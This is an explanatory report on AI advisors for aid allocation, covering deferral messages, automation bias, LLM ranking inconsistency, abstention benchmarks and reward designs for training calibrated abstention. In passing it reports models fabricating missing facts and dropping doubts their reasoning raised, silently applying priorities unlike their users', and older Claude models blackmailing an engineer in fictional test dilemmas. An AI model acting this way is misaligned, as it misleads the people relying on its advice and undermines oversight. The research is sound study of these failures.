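When the advisor defers, it can tell the coordinator that it has deferred, show her its best guess, or do both. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared these options using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They chose 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, selected so that its guess was right for exactly half, and asked 198 people whether each contained an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with each kind of message.

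| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

The last two rows follow from the averages the paper reports. People did better when told that the model had deferred, possibly because they looked harder at a photograph they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's guess undid most of that benefit.

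A medical experiment found that announcing deferral can be dangerous. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians treated three patients without AI. For the next six, half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones and a few right ones. The figures below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

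| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The researchers suggest that clinicians took "defers" to mean "no", or that the predictions still on screen drew their attention away from the missing one. An advisor that ranks three districts and defers on the fourth creates the same situation, and in aid, missing a need is usually a worse mistake than sending help that isn't needed.

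Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Missed treatments also rose much less among clinicians who had used such tools before (2 points, against 13 for the rest), though they differed in other ways too.

The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that deferral expressed no opinion, so adding "this does not mean need is low" to a message may not be enough. The advisor should also keep the hill district in its place on the list, ask a specific question about it and say what happens if nobody answers. These experiments did not test a message like that.

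### When to show the guess

Bondi and colleagues' results help to explain why a guess can mislead. On photographs where the model was wrong, seeing only its guess lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points compared with no message. Where it was right, the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct guess had fewer minds to change. If those two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would help only when its chance *p* of being right satisfied

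5.1*p* > 8.7(1 − *p*), so *p* > 63%

An advisor defers mainly where it is less reliable than usual, so many of its guesses will fall short of such a mark. The exact figure applies only to these photographs, and the researchers doubt that their results would hold for other tasks.

Wrong suggestions can have a much larger effect on professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the supposed AI suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically automation bias. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that the bias gets stronger as advice becomes harder to check,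 which is a particular problem when the advice is about a district nobody can visit.

But hiding every guess would also throw away useful information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose showing advice only where it is likely to improve the person's decision:

value of showing = error rate without the advice − error rate with it

In the study's data, people spotting fraudulent emails were right 79% of the time without a model's advice and 76% with it. For people naming objects in noisy pictures, advice raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. A rule that learned when to show advice reached about 81% accuracy on the emails by showing it for roughly the 30% where it seemed most likely to help. Showing advice on the hardest emails never beat showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases.

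The picture advice was a short list of possible answers, whereas the email advice was a single answer. The list format may be one reason the picture advice helped, though the tasks differed in many other ways. If so, it would be safer to show "between 11% and 45%" than "28%".

The researchers then tested their rule on 545 people. With pictures, accuracy was 80% when the rule determined when advice appeared and 77% when people chose for themselves. With emails, there was no clear difference. People followed email advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% when the rule supplied it. Hiding a doubtful guess behind a "show estimate" button is therefore a weak safeguard, since people who click may be especially inclined to believe the guess.

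An aid agency can rarely calculate how much showing a guess helps, because that takes many cases decided with and without advice, all with known outcomes. But it can check what data the guess is based on. If the model relies on the same old survey that the coordinator has read, it will probably repeat her mistakes, and the advisor should leave the guess out. If it uses recent rainfall and price data that she hasn't seen, the guess may add useful information. The advisor should then ask for her judgement first and show her the range and its sources afterwards, so that she doesn't start from the model's answer but can still revise her own.

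### When every district has a warning

Suppose an advisor ranks 60 districts and has badly misjudged 12 of them. If it flags all 60, each flagged district has a 20% chance of being one of the 12, the same as without flags. Staff with time for 15 phone calls would find three of the 12 on average. If the advisor flags only 15 districts and nine of them are among the 12, staff would find nine with the same number of calls. Staff who keep checking flagged districts and finding no mistakes will also stop reading the flags, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue.

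After the recent survey cuts, most districts on a list may lack a recent survey. The advisor should put a warning that applies to nearly all districts once, at the top, and flag an individual district only where the missing data could change who gets aid.

If fewer districts are flagged, staff may assume that a district without a flag is safe. In the puzzle experiment, when hedges were placed according to the model's uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% when there were no hedges at all. That difference could easily be chance, but the agency can guard against the problem with little effort by listing the date of the last survey beside every district, flagged or not.

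## How language models behave when asked to ration

A planner short of time could paste the district table into a general-purpose chatbot and ask where the convoy should go. Researchers have given language models similar choices, mostly between homeless households, between emergency patients, or between people who need a kidney. None of these studies involves famine relief, but they test behavior that would matter there.

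### Ranking the same people twice

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used the records of 1,584 households that had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. They showed a model two households' questionnaire answers at a time and asked which household should get scarce transitional housing. They did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, combined the model's choices into a full ranking, and repeated the whole process. The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers.

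They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

With figures this low, a family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the other.

A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), found much more consistent results. It used the same records plus those of 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, and tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a newer DeepSeek model of similar size. Two runs put about 93% to 97% of pairs in the same order.

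Both studies tested Llama-3-8B, so a better model can't explain all of the improvement. The later prompt defined vulnerability as the chance of needing help again within two years and included a request for a short reason with each choice. The researchers found that asking for a reason made the answers more consistent. The studies also differed in other ways, so they can't show how much each change contributed, but how an agency words its question may matter a great deal.

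Even with 95% agreement between runs, about 89 of the 1,770 pairs in a list of 60 districts would switch order, and a swap at the cutoff changes who gets food.

The follow-up also counted contradictions, where a model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Roughly 2% to 5% of all groups of three contained one, compared with 25% for random answers. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, but its comparisons contradicted each other more often than the other models' did on three of the four sets of records. An agency that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore pick the wrong model. Consistent rankings can also be wrong, and the follow-up didn't compare the models' rankings with caseworkers' decisions.

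#### Changing the order of the question

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each model saw the same 14 pairs 60 times, and its answers hardly varied. For the eight models with published figures, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers went against the majority choice, compared with 17.3% of people's answers.

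A model can answer the same prompt consistently and still change its answer when the prompt is worded differently. Reversing the order in which two patients were described changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 36% of pairs, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between young heavy drinkers and old light drinkers without seeing their earlier answers. Both chose whoever was labelled "Patient A".

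An agency that always listed its districts alphabetically could run the same prompt 60 times, get the same answer, and never notice that alphabetical order determined who got aid.

### Whose priorities the models follow

Many North American communities have ranked homeless households with a points system called the VI-SPDAT, which is meant to measure vulnerability. In *Street-Level AI*, the correlation between the models' rankings and these scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. With a second scoring system used in St. Louis, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.16.

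That doesn't prove the models were wrong, because critics have found biases in the VI-SPDAT itself. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also checked how often each ranking placed a household that received intensive housing support above one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the VI-SPDAT, about 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 51% and 57%, including the official ones. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available, so no ranking of need could predict their decisions very well.

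The researchers also gave eight models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households that 458 members of the public had judged in an earlier experiment. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the lower-risk household and one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured the higher-risk one. Most of the models therefore departed from the practice of US homeless services, which give priority to the most vulnerable. A chatbot might decide who gets the feeding centre's last bed in the same way, without telling the nurse.

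The kidney study found similar differences. When one patient ranked higher on every criterion, models and people nearly always agreed. On harder pairs, most models often chose the patient fewer people favoured. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

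#### Hidden costs in triage advice

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated a model's estimates from its priorities. They used written cases from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature Medicine* study of OpenAI's consumer health chatbot. They asked a model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, then asked it for triage advice in a separate conversation. They compared the answers to work out how many needless referrals the model treated as equal to one missed emergency.

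Researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three reasoning settings. The implied trade-off varied widely between models, and it could shift when only the reasoning setting changed. An agency that doesn't specify its own trade-off therefore gets whichever one the model applies.

Stating the costs in ordinary language generally moved the models' advice in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions closely. The two Claude models changed their advice less than the researchers asked, and some smaller models hardly changed theirs when they answered without a reasoning step. An agency should state its costs in the prompt and check that the advice changes as intended.

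The models were good at ranking patients by risk. With high reasoning, they gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But all 64 emergencies in that test were variations on two illnesses. With a definition of emergency that covered many more illnesses, the figure was 88% to 94%. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which is a problem for any rule with a fixed cutoff, such as the 1 in 11 cutoff for sending the convoy.

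### Declining to choose

Dickerson and colleagues repeated their kidney experiment with a third option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly every scenario. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, chose it much less often than people did.

The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other wordings, including "I need more information", but the models still rarely took the option. The profiles gave only each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants, so asking for more information would have been reasonable every time. Training on people's answers made four smaller models flip the coin more often, but mostly in cases where the person had chosen between the patients.

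Other studies gave models little chance to decline. In *Street-Level AI*, GPT-4 at first refused to choose between homeless households, saying it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it picked one. They needed a complete set of answers, but an agency's software could mistakenly discard every abstention, without anyone noticing, if it keeps retrying until the reply contains the name of a district.

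In *Can LLMs Rank?*, the models could answer "Tie" but not "cannot decide", and the homelessness prompt instructed them to pick the household that seemed modestly more vulnerable if the evidence was mixed. Sometimes a model named one case and then gave reasons for choosing the other, so a second model had to identify the intended choice.

A planner who asks a model for a confidence rating can't treat "high" as a sign that nothing important is missing. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed. The messages in that study contained every fact needed for the right answer, so the ratings might be different for incomplete cases.

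### When facts are missing

The *Nature Medicine* study came close to testing missing information directly. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency and state its confidence as a percentage. The prompt instructed it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

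These are the shares of correct answers on cases with a single right answer.

| Right advice | With test results | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 66% | 5% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 97% | 89% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 86% | 68% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 44% | 53% |
| All cases | 78% | 55% |

Without test results, ChatGPT Health became more cautious. Out of 240 answers, the number that were too urgent rose from 32 to 87, while the number that weren't urgent enough barely changed, from 21 to 22. Erring towards urgency is sensible when one more patient can always go to hospital. It is much less useful when there is only one aid convoy to send, because calling every unsurveyed district urgent doesn't help anyone choose between them.

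Extra data could also make a model miss a warning sign. In one case, where a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-help message in all 16 runs without test results and in none of the 16 runs with them. A district table full of rainfall and vegetation figures might similarly make a model overlook a report of a siege.

#### The dispute over missed emergencies

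The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 answers. Of those 33 misses, 28 came from a single scenario, a worsening asthma attack, and the other five involved a dangerous complication of diabetes. The chatbot missed none in 128 further tests with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies. The study is good evidence that it can miss an emergency that is still developing, but 52% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it does so.

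OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar objection on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran the original 60 cases and prompt unchanged, then rewrote the cases as ordinary patients' messages and let the models answer freely. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 82% to 79%, so the artificial format wasn't lowering the models' accuracy overall.

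On the four emergency cases, the models' advice wasn't urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time in free text. But every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough still told the patient to get care the same day. 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient was asked to check or report.

That is the most encouraging behaviour in any of these studies, because a good flag also states what information would change the advice. But this helps only if someone can get that information, and a patient can check their own breathing far more easily than a planner can check conditions in a besieged district.

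The required answer format can greatly change a model's advice in a single case. For an asthma case that the researchers wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. An agency that makes a model reply with only a district's name may lose the most important part of the advice.

#### Blanks and hidden figures

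Some people in the homelessness records hadn't answered every question. Pokharel and colleagues estimated how much each answer influenced the rankings. For single adults, a missing answer about where the person was living moved Llama's ranking slightly in one direction in the first run and slightly in the other in the second. The model didn't treat missing answers consistently, so a household's place could depend partly on which run the caseworker saw.

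In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had each model play one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure and say whether its own share was acceptable. In some versions they hid the other pirates' shares, and in others they showed the model everyone's. They also compared the models' answers with those of 150 people. The table shows how often people and four of the models accepted their share.

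| Who judged | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

Hiding the other shares made little difference to people, but it made the two smaller models much harder to satisfy and the two larger ones easier to satisfy. An agency can't assume that a model will become more cautious when given less information, and would have to test the model it plans to use.

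### Which models, and how far from famine relief

Researchers have tested fairly recent models on triage and fairness, but not on full rankings of homeless households.

| Study | Most capable models tested | Could the model decline to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| *Street-Level AI* | GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on ten pairs, but only two small models on full rankings | No |
| *Can LLMs Rank?* | Three small models | Only by calling a tie |
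| Dickerson and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, in some experiments |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | No |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only in free text |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The study offered no such option |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | No |

Newer, stronger models may well be steadier than the small ones in the homelessness studies, but there is less reason to expect them to share people's priorities. In the treasure experiment, GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model.

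That experiment is also the closest to a humanitarian test. Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with refugees in some versions and the treasure with disaster-relief supplies in others. With few exceptions, these changes didn't make the models' answers systematically stricter or more lenient. But the models were judging their own share, not deciding who should get aid, and none of the study's fairness rules depended on need.

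These experiments differ from famine relief most in why the data are missing. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed test results from every case, so a missing result was unrelated to how ill the patient was. *Can LLMs Rank?* left out emergency patients whose triage records were incomplete. None of the experiments tested whether a model would treat a gap like the hill district's as a possible sign of need.

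## Training a model to defer at the right times

Developers can train a language model to abstain when it should and to treat missing data as a possible sign of need, but they have to change what they reward and which cases they train on.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests are training them to guess.

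Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and penalise mistakes accordingly. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and does better to abstain. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 0.25 for abstaining.

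*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same three-way score in training and suggests a penalty as high as 100 for wrong answers in medical diagnosis. A model trained that way should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, so in aid allocation it would leave almost every case to the default.

The rule also treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose the model is 80% sure that a district is not in crisis. This exceeds the 75% target, so it answers "no crisis". But if missing a crisis is ten times as bad as sending needless aid, the 20% chance of crisis is enough that the agency should still send food. Developers should base the rewards on how bad the agency considers each outcome. The earlier figures, including the harm from delay, give the following rewards.

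| Advice | Reward if there is a crisis | Reward if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Send aid now | 0 | −1 |
| Send nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Check first | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The last row applies only if somebody will do the check. If nobody will do it and the default is no aid, abstaining should score the same as "send nothing".

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model trained on one set of costs may give poor advice when the costs change. Developers can instead train it to give a calibrated probability and let the agency set the cutoff.

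Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and what happened:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

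Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out at

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model's average score is highest when its stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if its stated confidence is 60% and 0.24 if it is 95%. The first part grows with *p*, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

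The point for correctness keeps a model from gaining by answering wrong on purpose. A model scored on the Brier score alone could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.09. Some other scoring rules don't prevent the problem. If developers replace the squared gap with a logarithmic score, the same honest answer averages −0.31, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose.

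#### Compared with prompting and a separate model

Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 questions that each depended on two key paragraphs. They had kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. They then measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on this task and on six unrelated sets of questions.

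| Method | Accuracy on the training task | Confidence gap there (points) | Gap on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Ordinary training, with a prompt to reason about uncertainty | 62.3% | 34 | 39 |
| Ordinary training, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 | 24 |
| Training with the combined reward | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

Ordinary training widened the gap on other tasks, which was 40 points before any of this training. Prompting helped only a little. The separate model, which the researchers trained to predict whether each answer was right, nearly matched the combined reward. When they repeated the experiment with mathematics, both methods had a gap of 10 points on the training task, and the separate model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

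Even the best method left a gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks. That is far too large for an advisor that should check first when the chance of crisis is between 6% and 17% and send food at once when it is above 17%.

### How well current models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lacked a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Others contained a false premise, depended on personal opinion or asked about something nobody knows. The researchers mainly measured how often each model abstained when it should have.

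Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions they came from, and they often made up the missing fact. Their written reasoning frequently included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still answer it.

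Later work suggests that the doubt disappears because models reason for too long. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to spot missing information, then kept trying to solve the problem. Training four small models with a penalty for reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average, and the models could still solve the questions that had answers.

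#### Results from autumn 2026

The models in AbstentionBench are now old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is estimated from the paper's other figures.

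| Model | Abstained with the right answer on offer | Abstained without it | Accuracy when it answered and the right answer was on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2% | 58% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake. That is harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain, and Astra was nearly always right when it did answer. The more worrying result is that abstention across all eight models rose by only five points when the correct answer was removed. Astra chose an option 37% of the time when one was correct and still chose one 26% of the time when none was. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some may be flawed. Even so, an agency should judge a model by whether it abstains more when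 an important input is missing, rather than by how often it abstains overall.

Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for abstaining, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most answers right (68%) but scored 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right but led with 54 because fewer than 5% of its answers were wrong. With the 75% target, the same answers would score about 45 for Gemini and 2 for Claude, so the choice of penalty can affect a score more than the choice of model.

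A good score on a knowledge test doesn't guarantee good advice about the hill district. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that a signal for detecting a model's wrong answers doesn't also detect questions nobody could answer. An advisor needs to recognize both, and recognizing unanswerable questions is closer to noticing that the only survey is eighteen months old.

### Building the training set

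Training on any of these question sets doesn't teach a model what a closed road may mean, so developers have to build a training set for that from past aid decisions.

Training should start with cases that have complete records and a known outcome. Each record should contain only what the agency knew at the time, since a clinic report that arrived in June couldn't have informed advice in April.

The next step is to hide inputs in the combinations that go missing together in practice. In the hill district, the survey, prices and clinic records are out of date, while rainfall data and reports of fighting are current. Hiding the same three inputs in a complete record from a similar district produces a case that looks like the hill district but has a known outcome.

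#### Why random removal teaches the wrong lesson

Deleting inputs at random would be easier, but it would teach the model that missing data are unrelated to whether there is a crisis. In 1,000 real records that include 200 crises, surveys might be missing in 60% of the crises but only 10% of the other cases.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey missing | 120 | 80 | 60% |
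| Survey present | 80 | 720 | 10% |

If developers instead delete 200 surveys at random, about 40 of the affected records (20%) will be from districts in crisis, the same share as in the full set. A model trained on these records would give a district with no survey a 20% chance of crisis if nothing else set it apart. With only one convoy to allocate, the model would rank that district behind a surveyed one with a 35% chance, although the unsurveyed district's true chance is 60%.

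Most research on abstention creates unanswerable questions by deleting or altering text in a similar way. *EARS* (2026) cautions that artificially altered questions may not resemble the ones users really ask or be unanswerable for the same reasons.

Developers who copy real patterns of missing inputs onto complete records also have to estimate how often besieged districts are in crisis. The complete records can't show this, because they come from districts where surveyors could still work. The estimate has to come from surveys done after roads reopened, interviews with people who fled, and the judgement of field staff. If it is 60%, for example, developers can give the crisis records more weight, so that crises make up 60% of the training cases with a siege's pattern of missing inputs. Because the estimate is uncertain, they should also train with a lower and a higher figure and see whether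 the advice changes.

#### Labelling the best response

Developers should group cases that looked alike at the time and label them with the response that would have had the lowest total penalty across the group. For example, they could take 100 similar cases and add up each response's penalties from the reward table. They shouldn't label each case by its own outcome, because good advice can turn out badly.

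| Crises among the 100 cases | Send aid to all | Send nothing | Check all first | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 120 | 74 | Abstain and ask for a check |
| 20 | 80 | 200 | 90 | Recommend aid, with a flag |

In the second group, 80 of the 100 districts turned out not to need the food, but sending it was still the best advice. If nobody could have checked, sending aid is the best label for both groups.

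The training set also needs many cases where abstaining is wrong. Developers can make two versions of the same record. In one, they hide a recent survey that would have decided the matter, so the model should abstain. In the other, they hide a rainfall figure but leave the survey in place, so the model should recommend as usual. Without such pairs, a model could learn to abstain whenever data are missing. Some records should have weak data that still settle the choice, such as 50 interviews in which 25 households were in crisis.

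The target response should say what information is missing and who could find it. Even small models can learn some of this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain and then explain what information it needed. It matched or beat much larger models that had no such training.

### When the outcomes are missing or wrong

Agencies usually learn what happened only in places that surveyors later reached. If developers drop the other cases, the model learns mostly from accessible districts. If they record "no crisis found" as "no crisis", it learns that besieged towns are safe.

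Trainers can sometimes label a case without knowing its outcome. Suppose 40 past districts had the same data gaps as the hill district, and surveyors later reached ten of them and found four in crisis. The crisis rate across all 40 is then between 4 in 40 (10%), if none of the other 30 was in crisis, and 34 in 40 (85%), if all of them were. Even the lowest possible rate is above the 9% cutoff for an agency that can't check first, so aid is the right label. This range doesn't help to rank the districts against each other. For that, the agency has to find out what happened in some of the other 30, preferably chosen at random so that the easiest to reach don't dominate again.

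Recorded outcomes can also be too low, because analysts' official grades tend to understate hunger where survey indicators conflict. The effect on training could be large near a cutoff. If the true rate of crisis in a group is 12% but the grades miss three in ten crises, the model will learn a rate of 8.4%. That is just below the 9% cutoff, so the model's advice would change from sending aid to sending nothing. Where the indicators conflict, developers should label the case under both a low and a high reading. If the best response is the same under both, they can use the case unchanged. Otherwise, the target response should be a flag that gives the range.

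### Models that learn to abstain too often

Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to abstain every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a maze. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, retreating to a nearby safe square earned *c*, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. In theory, a model should retreat only when its chance of success is below *c*, as with a confidence target. But when *c* was 0.3 or more, standard training quickly produced a model that always retreated, and when *c* was 0.1, the model almost stopped retreating.

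The model ends up retreating almost every time because it starts out bad at the maze. If it succeeds 20% of the time and gets a reward of 0.4 for retreating, retreating has the higher expected reward, so training makes it more common. Soon the model hardly ever tries the maze, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve. The same thing happened with a small language model trained on mathematics.

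Their solution changes what training maximises:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% success counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, so rare successes still strongly influence training even when the model nearly always abstains. On a hard mathematics competition, telling a model trained this way to be careful, rather than to always try, cut its errors from 79% of problems to 9%, while its success rate fell by only 3 percentage points.

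Aid developers can reduce the risk more simply by first training a model to forecast well, and only then giving it the option to abstain. Training a model to be cautious doesn't have to make it less useful. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), training three open models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions reduced both wrong answers and needless abstentions.

The training mixture can make an advisor overestimate how often it lacks the information it needs. Tsvilodub and colleagues used about 60% unanswerable questions and 40% answerable ones. Suppose an advisor trains on that mixture, but only 20% of its real cases lack the information needed for a recommendation. A case that would be 60% likely to be unanswerable in the training set is then only 20% likely to be unanswerable in use. Developers should correct for this difference or finish training on a realistic mixture.

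### Whether the lesson carries over

A model may learn to handle the data gaps in its training examples and still misread a new one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in attempts to stop older Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional dilemmas. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not results on separate, broader audits. That is arguably worse than no improvement, because the test no longer reveals the problem.

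Training examples that explained why a behaviour was right worked better than examples that only showed it. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well cut misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed why the behaviour was right, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, had a similar effect. These conversations were quite unlike the test, and the model trained on them also did better on the audits.

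In a related approach, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then applied the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents differed.

Blackmail and missing surveys have little in common, so these results are only weak evidence about aid, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on thousands of copies of the hill district example. Examples should explain why a siege raises concern when a budget cut may not, and they should cover floods, phone outages and ministries that refuse access as well as closed roads. There is some direct evidence that abstention can carry over to subjects outside the training data. When told to be careful, the model that Arora and colleagues trained only on mathematics also abstained more appropriately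 on AbstentionBench's questions about medicine, history and other subjects.

### What an agency can afford to train

Few agencies have enough records to retrain a language model for this task. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 examples, and a country that grades 60 districts three times a year would need 111 years to produce that many. Hiding inputs in ten ways turns one year's 180 records into 1,800 examples, but if a fifth of the records are crises, the model still learns from only 36 crises.

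Prompting is an easy way to encourage deferral. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, without many more needless abstentions. But prompting is unlikely to correct a model's probabilities, since it barely narrowed the confidence gap in Damani's experiment.

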